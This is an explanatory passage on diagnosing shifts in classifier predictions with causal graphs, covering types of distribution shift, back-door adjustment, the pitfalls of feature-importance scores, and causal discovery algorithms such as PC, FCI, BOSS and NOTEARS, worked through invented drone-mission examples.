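# Using learned causal graphs to diagnose why a classifier's predictions shift between operating scenarios

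## Why predictions shift between scenarios, and what a causal graph adds

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category or gives the probability of an outcome, such as a patient dying in hospital or a drone completing its mission. Developers fit the model to past data and then use it in an operating scenario, such as a particular hospital, military base, season or camera configuration. If the data there differ from the training data, which statisticians call distribution shift, a classifier that did well in training may fail. One way to find out why is to use a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. Experts can draw the graph from their knowledge of the field, or causal discovery algorithms can infer it from recorded data, usually with some background knowledge.

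*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional case in which the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. A model that predicts sepsis works well at the hospital where it was developed but badly at another. The inputs at the two hospitals have different distributions, so the investigators give more weight to training cases that resemble the second hospital's patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient. The remedy is to calibrate the devices.

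### Kinds of distribution shift

Let $X$ stand for a classifier's inputs and $Y$ for the outcome. Their joint distribution factors in two ways,

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

and the standard names for shifts go by the factor that changes. In a covariate shift the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ does not, as when a model trained on young patients goes into use with old ones. In a label shift the outcome rate $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ does not: a disease is commoner at one hospital but has the same symptoms at both. In a concept shift the relation $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes, perhaps because a new treatment protocol alters the prognosis of patients with the same features. Butler and colleagues, from whom these examples come, add the case in which $P(X \mid Y)$ changes and $P(Y)$ stays constant, such as a new scanner that renders the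 same disease differently. In healthcare, they write, mixtures are more common than pure cases.

Changes in inputs and outcome rates are the more tractable ones. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), reweighting and similar techniques can often correct them in part, whereas neither standard transfer learning nor domain adaptation offers a guarantee once $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. But these names describe patterns in data, and one pattern can have quite different origins. Under label shift, for example, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability in the new scenario as

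$$P'(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P'(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(x \mid y')\,P'(y')},$$

so $P(Y \mid X)$ changes too, even though the disease works exactly as before. The new outcome rate is all one needs to repair the prediction. If the disease had begun to produce different symptoms, $P(Y \mid X)$ would also change, and the new outcome rate would not be enough.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, is assumed to stay the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that is trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. The photographs contain no evidence that the relation holds for cartoons, although the assumption seems safe because a cartoon cat is still a cat. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in $P(Y \mid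 X)$ is ill-defined where the inputs of two settings do not overlap.

Knowing which variable causes which helps explain a shift in predictions. *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the mechanism leading from cause to effect carries no information about the distribution of the cause. If $X$ causes $Y$, a change in $P(X)$ is then no reason to expect a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. In handwritten digit recognition, $Y$ causes $X$, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If the images change, either people are writing different digits or they are writing the same digits differently, and one has to find out which before correcting anything. The analysis covers only two variables with no hidden common cause. Its central assumption can also fail in institutions. For example, a hospital that begins to admit sicker patients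 may well change how it treats them at the same time.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph corresponds to a recipe for generating data, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes (its parents) and some independent noise. The mechanism of a variable is the way its distribution depends on those parents. If the graph has no cycles, which makes it a directed acyclic graph or DAG, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms:

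$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i).$$

A distribution shift is then a change in one or more factors of this product. Butler and colleagues mark where the change occurs by adding a context variable, a node that represents the hospital or time period and has arrows into the variables whose factors differ.

Larger graphs consist of three small patterns, which *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) defines as chain, fork and collider. In a chain, $X \to M \to Y$, the middle variable is a mediator, one of the routes by which $X$ affects $Y$. The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) reports that 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants were admitted, but that the rates within departments were about the same. Gender influenced the choice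 of department, and department influenced admission. Comparing applicants within departments excludes that route and addresses only the direct effect of gender.

In a fork, $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$, the variable $Z$ is a confounder, a common cause that makes $X$ and $Y$ correlate even if neither affects the other. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a toy population in which lack of exercise causes both excess weight and heart disease. Overweight people in this population have more heart disease than others, but making everybody overweight would leave the rate of heart disease unchanged at 1/6.

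A collider is a common effect, $X \to C \leftarrow Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are independent until we condition on $C$. Suppose either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put a person in hospital. Among inpatients, the diseases will be negatively correlated, because a patient without one probably has the other.

An intervention, such as making everybody overweight, sets a variable to a value regardless of its usual causes. In the graph, this means deleting every arrow into that variable. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the distribution of $Y$ after an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ is its distribution among the cases where $X$ happens to equal $x$. For a yes/no outcome, the average causal effect is the difference in outcome rates between two interventions.

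Analysts can often estimate that effect without intervening, provided that the right variables are on record. Misleading association between $X$ and $Y$ comes through back-door paths, which start with an arrow into $X$. Conditioning on a confounder or on a middle link of a chain blocks such a path. A collider blocks it already, as long as nobody conditions on the collider or its descendants. A set of variables $Z$ satisfies the back-door criterion, and so is a valid adjustment set, if it contains no descendant of $X$ and blocks every back-door path. In that case, as *BayesIMP* (2021) states the theorem (with an integral in place of the sum),

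$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

The formula averages the outcome rate for $x$ across the strata of $z$, weighting each stratum by its share of the whole population, $P(z)$. An ordinary comparison instead weights each stratum by its share of the cases with $X = x$, $P(z \mid x)$. Each value of $x$ must also occur in every stratum, because otherwise some of the outcome rates are undefined.

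### An invented example with two drone bases

The numbers below are invented, but the setting resembles that of AIR, a tool that checks a drone-mission classifier against causal estimates. Bases A and B fly the same number of missions. A command centre knows each mission's region before it picks a base, and it gives A mostly easy regions and B mostly hard ones. The causal graph has three arrows: region → base, region → success and base → success.

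| | Base A | Base B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of missions in easy regions | 80% | 20% | |
| Success rate in easy regions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Success rate in hard regions | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Success rate over all missions | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Success rate adjusted for region | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Success rate if assignments are swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | −0.14 |

The raw difference between the bases is 0.34. Region is a confounder and forms a valid adjustment set on its own. Half of all missions go to easy regions, so the back-door formula gives success rates of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 for A and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60 for B. Flying a mission from A rather than B therefore raises its chance of success by 0.10. The remaining 0.24 arises because A's share of missions to easy regions is 0.6 higher than B's, and an easy region adds 0.4 to the success rate.

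This analysis depends on the arrow from region to base. If there were no command centre and each base flew to the regions around it, base would influence region, region would be a mediator, and the total effect of the base would be the full 0.34, of which 0.10 is direct. The first four rows of the table would be the same. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that data cannot verify the assumptions behind an adjustment, and it reviews mixed evidence on how well observational methods work in practice. In medicine, two reviews found that observational studies mostly agreed with randomized trials. In online advertising, a large comparison found that observational methods often failed to reproduce the experimental result, even with extensive data on users.

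Suppose the command centre swaps the assignments, so that A gets 20% easy regions and B gets 80%. A classifier whose only input is the base still predicts a success probability of 0.82 for A and 0.48 for B, but A now succeeds in 0.58 of its missions and B in 0.72, so the classifier ranks the bases in the wrong order. If it predicts success whenever the probability is above one half, its accuracy over both bases falls from 0.67 to 0.43. Only P(base | region) has changed in the product P(region) × P(base | region) × P(success | base, region). Each base is as likely as before to succeed in a given region.

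For this classifier, the swap is a concept shift because P(success | base) changes. For a classifier that takes both base and region as inputs, it is a covariate shift because P(success | base, region) stays the same and only the mix of missions changes. So the type of shift depends partly on which inputs the developers chose, but in the graph, the change is in the assignment rule in both cases.

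### Outcome, prediction and error

"Why did the classifier get it wrong?" can be a question about the outcome, the prediction or the error, and the answers differ. In the example, region and base both affect the outcome, region more strongly. The base-only classifier's prediction depends directly only on the base. The error is the mismatch between prediction and outcome. It grew because of the rule for assigning missions, which is not an input to the classifier and affects success only through the choice of base.

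Feature-importance scores measure how features affect a model's prediction. A common one, the Shapley value, is the average change in the model's expected prediction when a feature's value becomes known, taken over the possible sets of other features already known. For the base-only classifier, it is +0.17 for each mission from A and −0.17 for each mission from B. These values are unchanged after the swap because the classifier and the number of missions per base stay the same, so monitoring the scores alone would not reveal that accuracy has dropped by 0.24.

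The scores also do not reliably show what causes the outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers with known causal effects and trained a model to predict who would renew a subscription (*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, in the documentation for the Shapley software SHAP). Discounts, advertising spend and reported bugs had the highest importance scores. The model predicted a higher chance of renewal for customers who reported more bugs, although in the simulation reporting a bug had no effect and encountering one slightly lowered renewal. The association arose because customers who needed the product more were more likely both to report bugs and to renew. Advertising also had no effect, but it scored highly because it was correlated with monthly usage and recent upgrades, which did affect renewal. Adjusting for those two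 features removed advertising's apparent effect, but the same correction was not possible for bug reports because the data did not record customers' need for the product.

Colliders can also make Shapley values misleading. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) simulates a blood-glucose test for diabetes on patients who have eaten breakfast against the doctor's orders, so both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading. The Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for prediction, because the breakfast explains a high reading that would otherwise suggest diabetes, but it would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast prevents the disease. The paper's modified score intervenes on the other features instead of conditioning on them, and it gives breakfast no importance. However, computing the score requires the causal graph, and the paper's analysis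 assumes no hidden confounders.

*Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) found that importance scores matched the known effects in simulations where every variable caused the outcome independently of the others, but could be very misleading under other structures. Even as descriptions of a prediction, the scores need care, because there is more than one version of Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) examines a mortality model for 25,535 people that does not use body mass index. One version gives body mass index zero importance, while another gives it positive importance because it correlates with features that the model does use.

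Accuracy per scenario measures error but does not locate its source. Even if the classifier that uses both base and region has its four probabilities exactly right, its accuracy at base A falls from 0.82 to 0.58 when the assignments are swapped, the same drop as for the base-only classifier. Success in A's hard regions has a probability of 0.5, so either prediction is right half the time. After the swap, the two classifiers have identical accuracy at A, although the base-only classifier is badly miscalibrated there and the other is as good as any classifier with those inputs can be.

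Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider six causal structures by which subgroups of a population can differ. Even the best possible model does not guarantee equal performance across subgroups under any of these structures. They propose comparing a subgroup's score with the whole population's score after reweighting the population to match the subgroup on some variable. If the inputs cause the outcome and only their distribution differs, matching on inputs removes the gap. If only the outcome rate differs, matching on the outcome removes it, provided that the model does not use subgroup membership as an input. For the other structures, neither kind of matching is enough in general to remove the gap. On US census data, matching on inputs accounted for more of the gaps between racial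 and ethnic groups when the task was to predict income than when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance.

However, a model may still fit poorly even if the gap between groups disappears under matching. Where only the inputs differ between groups, any model that ignores group membership passes the test, no matter how bad it is, because the test compares groups and does not measure fit. Pfohl and colleagues advise using knowledge of the causal structure to choose which variables to match on. Without that knowledge, the same comparison can still test whether the outcome is independent of the group given the inputs, and the result is evidence about the graph.

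## How an algorithm learns a causal graph from observational data

The analysis of the two drone bases started from a graph that somebody had already drawn. Causal discovery algorithms infer the graph from observational data, which are records of what happened without the analyst intervening. They can do this because a causal graph limits which variables can be correlated. If temperature affects a drone's fuel use only by putting ice on the wings, temperature and fuel use should be unrelated among flights with the same amount of ice. Many of the algorithms look for such patterns in the data and discard the graphs that don't fit them.

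### Assumptions and independence tests

Inferring a causal graph from correlations requires assumptions. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables it does not affect, even indirectly) given its parents. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. Causal sufficiency means that the dataset includes every common cause of its variables, so there are no hidden confounders.

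Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give the example

$$Y = \alpha X + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad Z = \beta Y - \alpha\beta X + \varepsilon_Z,$$

where the noise terms are independent of $X$ and of each other. $X$ affects $Z$ both directly and through $Y$, but substituting for $Y$ gives $Z = \beta\varepsilon_Y + \varepsilon_Z$, which does not contain $X$ at all. An algorithm that relies on faithfulness will find $X$ and $Z$ independent and conclude that there is no arrow between them. Exact cancellation would usually be a coincidence, but control systems come close to it by design. An autopilot that holds a drone at constant altitude removes most of the correlation between updraughts and altitude.

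A conditional independence test starts from the hypothesis that $X$ and $Y$ are independent given a set of variables $Z$, and rejects it if the data would be too surprising under that hypothesis. For continuous variables the usual choice is Fisher's Z test. It takes the partial correlation $\hat\rho$, the correlation that remains between $X$ and $Y$ after subtracting what $Z$ predicts linearly about each, and computes

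$$\sqrt{n-|Z|-3}\;\,|\operatorname{arctanh}\hat\rho\,|,$$

where $n$ is the number of records and $|Z|$ the number of variables in $Z$. A value above 1.96 rejects independence at the 5% significance level. With 500 missions and one variable in $Z$, a partial correlation of −0.42 gives about 10, and one of 0.03 gives 0.7. The algorithms treat every failure to reject as independence, although a small sample may simply be too small to reveal a real dependence.

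Fisher's Z test assumes linear relations and Gaussian noise, and it can miss a cause when these assumptions fail. *Salesforce CausalAI Library* (Arpit, Fernandez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a variable $X$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. If $X$ is −1, $Y$ is 0, and if $X$ is 1, $Y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. $X$ causes $Y$, but their correlation is zero. The chi-squared and G² tests, which are for categorical data, would detect this dependence because they compare the number of records in each cell of a table with the number expected under independence. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of conditioning variables, so many cells soon hold few records or none. Data that mix categories with continuous measurements are also hard to test, and Averin and colleagues list doing so without first binning the measurements as an open problem.

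### The PC algorithm on five variables

Suppose the records of drone missions contain temperature (T), humidity (H), ice on the wings (I), fuel use (F) and mission success (S). The true graph, which the analyst does not know, is T → I ← H and I → F → S.

The standard algorithm for such a problem is PC, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Tetrad's *PC* manual page traces it to their 1991 paper. The Center for Causal Discovery distributes Tetrad, a desktop program for causal search, and causal-learn, a Python translation and extension of Tetrad.

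PC begins by joining every pair of variables, which makes ten edges here. It then removes an edge whenever it finds a set of other variables given which the pair is independent. It tries the empty set first, then single variables, then pairs and so on, choosing them only from the current neighbours of one of the two variables under test. For each edge it removes, it stores the set that did the job, called the separating set. If all the tests give the right answer, six edges disappear:

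| Edge | Separating set | Reason in the true graph |
|---|---|---|
| T–H | empty | The only path between them runs through the collider I |
| T–F | I | Temperature affects fuel use only through ice |
| H–F | I | Humidity affects fuel use only through ice |
| T–S | I | Ice blocks the path from temperature to success |
| H–S | I | Ice blocks the path from humidity to success |
| I–S | F | Ice affects success only through fuel use |

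Either I or F can separate T from S and H from S, and PC stores whichever it tries first. The edges T–I, H–I, I–F and F–S survive all the tests. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) states the principle that two variables are adjacent exactly when they are dependent given every subset of the others. Checking this directly would take 8 tests for each of the 10 pairs, 80 in all. PC needs at most 40 different tests here, because it stops testing a pair once the two variables are separated and ignores variables that are no longer neighbours.

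To find the directions of the edges, PC looks for three variables in which the outer two each share an edge with the middle one but not with each other. The middle variable is a collider if and only if it is not in the separating set of the outer two, a rule that *Improving Accuracy and Scalability of the PC Algorithm by Maximizing P-value* (2016) gives in pseudocode. T and H both share an edge with I, and their separating set is empty, so PC draws T → I ← H. In a chain or fork with I in the middle, T and H would have been dependent until PC conditioned on I.

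Suppose all variables have variance 1, each unit of temperature lowers ice by 0.6, and each unit of humidity raises it by 0.5. Temperature and humidity have a correlation of 0, but their partial correlation given ice is 0.43. Among flights with equal ice, the warmer ones tend to be more humid, because the extra humidity offsets the effect of the warmth.

The other directions follow from this collider. PC has already separated T from F by conditioning on I, so I cannot be a collider between them. Since the arrow from T points into I, the edge between I and F must point away from I, giving I → F. The same argument applied to I, F and S gives F → S, which completes the graph. Both steps use one of Meek's four rules, which orient further edges without creating a new collider or a cycle.

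The result depends heavily on the test of independence between T and H. If that test wrongly rejects independence, the edge between T and H stays. Because the two variables on either side of I are then adjacent, PC finds no collider and leaves all five edges undirected. At a 5% significance level, this happens in about one dataset in twenty, even if there are no other errors.

causal-learn's *PC* uses the 5% level and Fisher's Z test unless the user chooses otherwise. It returns a matrix in which 1 stands for an arrowhead at one end of an edge and −1 for a tail, so an edge with −1 at both ends has no direction. The original algorithm can give different graphs for the same data depending on the order of the columns. A later version, PC-stable, waits until it has finished all the tests of one size before it updates the list of neighbours, so the order no longer affects which edges survive.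 causal-learn uses this version by default.

### Graphs that no independence test can tell apart

Now suppose nobody recorded humidity. Humidity directly affects only ice, so leaving it out does not create a hidden common cause, and all of PC's assumptions still hold. PC finds the edges T–I–F–S. I separates T from F, and F separates I from S, so there is no collider. PC needs a collider to orient its first edges, so it leaves all three undirected.

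There are eight ways to direct three edges, and four of them contain no collider:

- T → I → F → S
- T ← I → F → S
- T ← I ← F → S
- T ← I ← F ← S

These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, meaning that they imply exactly the same independences. More data of the same kind would therefore not help to choose between them. But they imply different effects of interventions. De-icing the wings would change the success rate in the first two graphs but not in the last two, and the final graph implausibly makes mission success a cause of the weather.

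Two DAGs are equivalent if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose parents are not joined by an edge. Zhang (2012), in *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs*, credits this criterion to Verma and Pearl. PC therefore returns a completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG), which has an arrow where all the graphs in the equivalence class agree on an edge's direction and a plain line where they do not. With humidity in the dataset, the class contains only one graph, so every edge in the CPDAG is an arrow. Including humidity determines the direction of the edge between fuel use and success, even though humidity has no edge to either variable.

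### Hidden common causes and FCI

PC can go wrong if a common cause is missing from the records. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that ice (I) does not affect fuel use (F), but unrecorded storms affect both. Temperature (T) also affects ice, and payload weight (P) also affects fuel use. T and F are then independent without any conditioning, so PC's rule makes I a collider, and the edge between I and F must point into I. I and P are also independent, so the same rule makes F a collider, and that edge must also point into F. causal-learn has several settings for resolving this conflict, including letting the later arrow overwrite the earlier one, but any single arrow between I and F would be wrong because neither affects the other.

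Fast Causal Inference, or FCI, drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. It removes edges as PC does and then runs a further round of tests, because with hidden causes it may take variables that are neighbours of neither member of a pair to separate them. FCI then puts a circle at both ends of every remaining edge and replaces the circles with arrowheads or tails where the evidence allows it. The result is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Following the definitions in *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018), an arrowhead at a variable means that it is not an ancestor (a direct or indirect cause) of the variable at the other end, and a tail means that it is. If the data are free of selection bias, the edges read as follows, with "o" for a circle:

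| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A is a direct or indirect cause of B |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and hidden common causes link them |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A, but A may cause B or a hidden common cause may link them |
| A o–o B | The data do not settle either end |

Zhang proved that the full set of orientation rules finds every arrowhead and tail on which all members of the equivalence class agree. So if the tests are right, every circle marks a place where one graph in the class has a tail and another has an arrowhead, as *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains.

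In the storm example, FCI returns T o→ I ↔ F ←o P, where the double-headed arrow correctly means that neither ice nor fuel use affects the other. In the original example, it returns T o→ I ←o H and I → F → S. FCI is less definite than PC about whether the weather affects ice, because a hidden variable that affects both temperature and ice would produce the same independences as an arrow from temperature to ice.

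An arrow in a PAG does not in general rule out an additional hidden common cause. Ancestral graphs allow only one edge between two variables, and *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) notes that they omit the double-headed edge if one of the variables also causes the other. This matters for adjustment because a hidden common cause would bias an estimate of the effect. In the example, we can rule one out for I → F. If a hidden variable affected both ice and fuel use, conditioning on ice would make that variable correlate with temperature, and temperature would then correlate with fuel use among flights with equal ice. The tests found no such correlation.

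FCI also allows for selection bias, where a record's presence in the dataset depends on the variables under study, as with the two unrelated diseases among hospital inpatients. Records from only the drones that returned from their missions could mislead in the same way. FCI represents some of these cases with undirected edges, which have a tail at both ends in a PAG.

FCI's extra generality requires a lot of computation, which can grow faster than exponentially with the number of variables, according to Averin and colleagues. *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025) presents faster hybrids, such as BOSS-FCI and FCIT, which begin with a score-based search and use independence tests to allow for hidden causes.

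### Searching for the graph with the best score

Score-based algorithms compare whole graphs instead of relying on one test at a time. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which Andrews, Ramsey and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Scalable and Accurate Discovery of DAGs*, write in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{BIC}(G) = \sum_v \left( \ell_v - \frac{\lambda}{2}\, k_v \log n \right).$$

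Here $\ell_v$ measures how well the parents of variable $v$ predict it (the maximized log-likelihood), $k_v$ is the number of parameters this takes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the complexity penalty. Adding an arrow never worsens the fit, but it raises the penalty, so the best graph includes an arrow only if it improves the fit by more than it raises the penalty.

Five variables allow 29,281 DAGs, and the number grows faster than exponentially, so scoring them all soon becomes impossible. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) instead starts with a graph that has no edges. According to the Center for Causal Discovery, it adds edges as long as an addition raises the score, then removes edges as long as a removal raises it.

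Best Order Score Search (BOSS) instead searches over orderings of the variables. Five variables have only 120 orderings. For each ordering, BOSS selects each variable's parents from the variables that precede it. It then moves one variable at a time to the position that gives the highest score, until no move raises the score. An optional final phase removes edges in the same way as GES.

The mission example shows why the final phase matters. Suppose BOSS has unlimited data and starts from the order S, F, I, T, H, the reverse of the causal one. It selects S as the parent of F, F as the parent of I, and I as the parent of T. For H it selects both I and T, because temperature and humidity are dependent given ice. The resulting graph fits the data perfectly but has five edges instead of four. Only an order with T and H first, followed by I, F and S, gives four edges. No single move produces such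 an order, so the search over orderings ends immediately. The final phase can still remove the edge between T and H, because the class also contains a graph in which both point into I, and removing the edge from that graph gives the true one. Andrews and colleagues prove that with this phase, BOSS finds the right class from any starting order if the sample is large enough. They left the phase out of their own simulations because it did not appear to improve the results.

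GES and BOSS need no separate independence tests, but like PC's, their guarantees require the causal Markov condition, faithfulness and a dataset that includes all common causes. The score must also suit the data. For example, it should assume Gaussian noise only where that is reasonable. Both algorithms return an equivalence class because, for Gaussian or categorical data, all graphs in the class get the same BIC score. Without humidity in the dataset, both would leave the edges in T–I–F–S undirected, as PC does.

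### Directions from the noise

With stronger assumptions about the noise, an algorithm can distinguish graphs within an equivalence class. LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, assumes that each variable is a linear function of its parents plus independent non-Gaussian noise, and that no common causes are hidden. It returns a single DAG with a weight on each arrow.

A small example shows how an algorithm can infer the direction of an edge. Let $X$ and $N$ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let $Y = X + N$. If we predict $Y$ from $X$, the error is $N$, which is independent of $X$. If we predict $X$ from $Y$, the best linear prediction is $Y/2$, with error $(X-N)/2$. This error is 0 when $Y$ is −2 or 2, but −1 or 1 when $Y$ is 0. It is therefore uncorrelated with $Y$ but not independent of it, so we can rule out a linear model in which $Y$ causes $X$ with independent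 noise. If $X$ and $N$ were Gaussian, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and we could not infer the direction from the data.

Additive noise models apply the same idea to curved relations, $Y = f(X) + N$. RESIT, a method Averin and colleagues mention, fits a regression and then tests whether the errors are independent of the predictors. If $f$ is not linear, the wrong direction usually fails the test even when the noise is Gaussian. These methods could orient the chain T–I–F if the relations met their assumptions. Mission success is harder to include because a yes/no outcome is not a smooth function of fuel use plus independent noise.

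### Continuous optimization with NOTEARS

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search through separate graphs with a problem that ordinary numerical optimizers can handle. Their method, NOTEARS, assumes linear relations and stores the strength of the arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$ as the entry $w_{ij}$ of a matrix $W$. It then solves

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert X - XW\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W\circ W}\right) - d = 0.$$

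The first term is the squared error from predicting every variable from its parents, and the second penalizes large weights and pushes many weights to zero. The function $h$ measures cycles in the graph of $d$ variables. It squares every weight and sums over all routes that follow arrows back to their starting point. For two variables with weight $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other, $h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$, which is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero. Because $h$ changes smoothly with the weights, the optimizer can reduce the cycles gradually.

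NOTEARS finishes by setting small weights to zero and returning one weighted graph. Zheng and colleagues guarantee only that the optimizer reaches a stationary point, which may not be the best solution, although the scores in their experiments were close to the best possible. They also cite results showing that minimizing the squared error can recover the true DAG without assuming faithfulness.

PC can leave some edges undirected, so a method that returns a single graph with every arrow in place needs some other basis for the directions. *Estimation of Structural Causal Model via Sparsely Mixing Independent Component Analysis* (2020) objects that a linear model does not determine the graph without a further condition, such as Gaussian noise of equal variance for every variable. With two variables and no penalty on weights, the squared error is lower when the arrow starts at the variable with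 the smaller variance. This direction is correct if the noise variances are equal, because the effect's variance includes variance from its cause plus that of its own noise. Otherwise the direction may depend on the units. Converting temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its variance by 3.24, which could be enough to reverse an arrow.

### Tiers of background knowledge

An analyst often knows facts about the direction of causation that the data cannot reveal. Causal search programs accept this knowledge as lists of required and forbidden arrows. The analyst can also group variables into tiers by time, which forbids arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. causalDisco's *Incorporating Knowledge*, part of the documentation for an R causal discovery package, converts three tiers of two variables each into a list of 12 forbidden arrows. Arrows within a tier can still run in either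 direction.

For the drone missions, the tiers could be temperature and humidity, then ice, then fuel use, then success. This ordering forbids 9 of the 20 possible arrows, including every arrow from success. If humidity is left out, only T → I → F → S remains of the four graphs in the equivalence class.

How much a piece of knowledge helps depends on which edge it directs. If we know only that success comes last, we can direct the edge F → S, but the other two edges stay undirected and three graphs remain. Knowing only that ice does not cause temperature is more useful, even though it does not concern the outcome. It gives us T → I, and because I is not a collider, I → F and F → S follow.

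Tiers can also reduce the number of tests an algorithm runs. A variable's parents are never in a later tier, and conditioning on them is enough to separate the variable from any earlier one not adjacent to it. An algorithm deciding whether temperature affects ice therefore doesn't need to condition on fuel use or success. In *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*, Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that uses tiers. They developed it because causal discovery is sensitive to statistical errors, which they write has kept it rare in biomedical research. *Tools for Causal Discovery on Observational Data* (Kristensen, Fabricius-Bjerre and colleagues, 2026) documents the causalDisco package, which contains time-ordered versions of PC, GES and FCI.

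Incorrect background knowledge harms the result as much as correct knowledge helps it, because the algorithm cannot overrule it. Tetrad's *Knowledge Box* page recommends starting with tiers and adding only constraints that one can defend. Even tiers need thought, because a hospital may record a diagnosis days after the disease began. Users should also check how their software handles the constraints. For example, causalDisco's own algorithms ignore required arrows and give a warning, while its interface to another package, pcalg, can forbid an edge only in both directions at once.

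### Reading the drivers of an outcome from the graph

In the graph, the parents of mission success are its direct causes among the recorded variables, and fuel use is the only one. Ice, temperature and humidity are ancestors of success but not parents, so they affect it only through fuel use.

Suppose the drones also have a warning light W that comes on when ice forms. PC would find I → W by the same argument that gave I → F. The light correlates with failure because ice causes both, but no directed path leads from W to S, so removing the bulb would not prevent mission failures.

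A classifier may ignore variables that cause the outcome and use others that do not, as the subscription model did with bug reports. Once fuel use is known, ice provides no further information about success, so the best possible classifier with access to all the variables would ignore ice, even though de-icing would raise the success rate.

If the algorithm returns an equivalence class, a variable is a definite cause only if it is an ancestor of the outcome in every member. Without humidity or tiers, fuel use is an ancestor of success in three of the four graphs, ice in two and temperature in one, so none of them is a definite cause. These fractions are not probabilities. In the PAG that FCI returns for all five variables, ice and fuel use are definite causes of success. Temperature and humidity are only possible causes, because their edges have circles.

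Distinguishing causes from correlates helps explain why predictions shift. At a colder base, the temperature distribution changes, so more ice forms and more missions fail, but a classifier based on fuel use remains correct because P(S | F) is the same. At a base with more sensitive warning lights, missions succeed as often as before, but a classifier based on the light predicts too many failures because P(W | I) has changed, which does not affect whether a mission succeeds.

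## Learning one graph from data gathered in several scenarios

PC, FCI and the other algorithms described so far assume that all records come from one unchanging process. Missions flown from two bases break that assumption if the bases differ in weather, equipment or targets. Learning a separate graph for each base leaves less data for each test. Putting all the missions in one table keeps the sample large, but unless the table records each mission's base, the algorithm may find causal links that exist at neither base.

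### False edges from unmarked data

Suppose ice forms on 10% of flights at base A and 50% at base B. Heavy payloads are carried on 20% of A's flights and 60% of B's, and at each base ice and payload are unrelated. If a table pools equal numbers of flights from both bases, 53% of the flights with ice carry a heavy payload, compared with 34% of the flights without ice. PC would therefore put an edge between ice and payload.

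Differences between bases can also create false edges between variables at opposite ends of a chain. Without humidity, the chain from the previous section is temperature → ice → fuel use → success. The bases now have the same weather, but B has weaker de-icing equipment and harder targets, so the mechanisms of ice and success differ between bases. PC would join ice to success because the base affects both. It would also join temperature to success. Ice is a collider between temperature and base, so conditioning on ice, or on its effect, fuel use, makes temperature correlate with the base and therefore with success. *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an abstract version of this example, in which PC and FCI both return the two false edges.

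Methods that infer causal direction from the noise can also fail. In another of their examples, $V_2 = 0.3V_1 + E$ in one dataset and $V_2 = 0.7V_1 + E$ in the other, with $E$ independent of $V_1$ in both. A single line fitted to the merged data has a slope between the two, so its errors depend on the cause, $V_1$, and a method such as LiNGAM cannot recognize the correct direction.

### What an arrow from the context variable means

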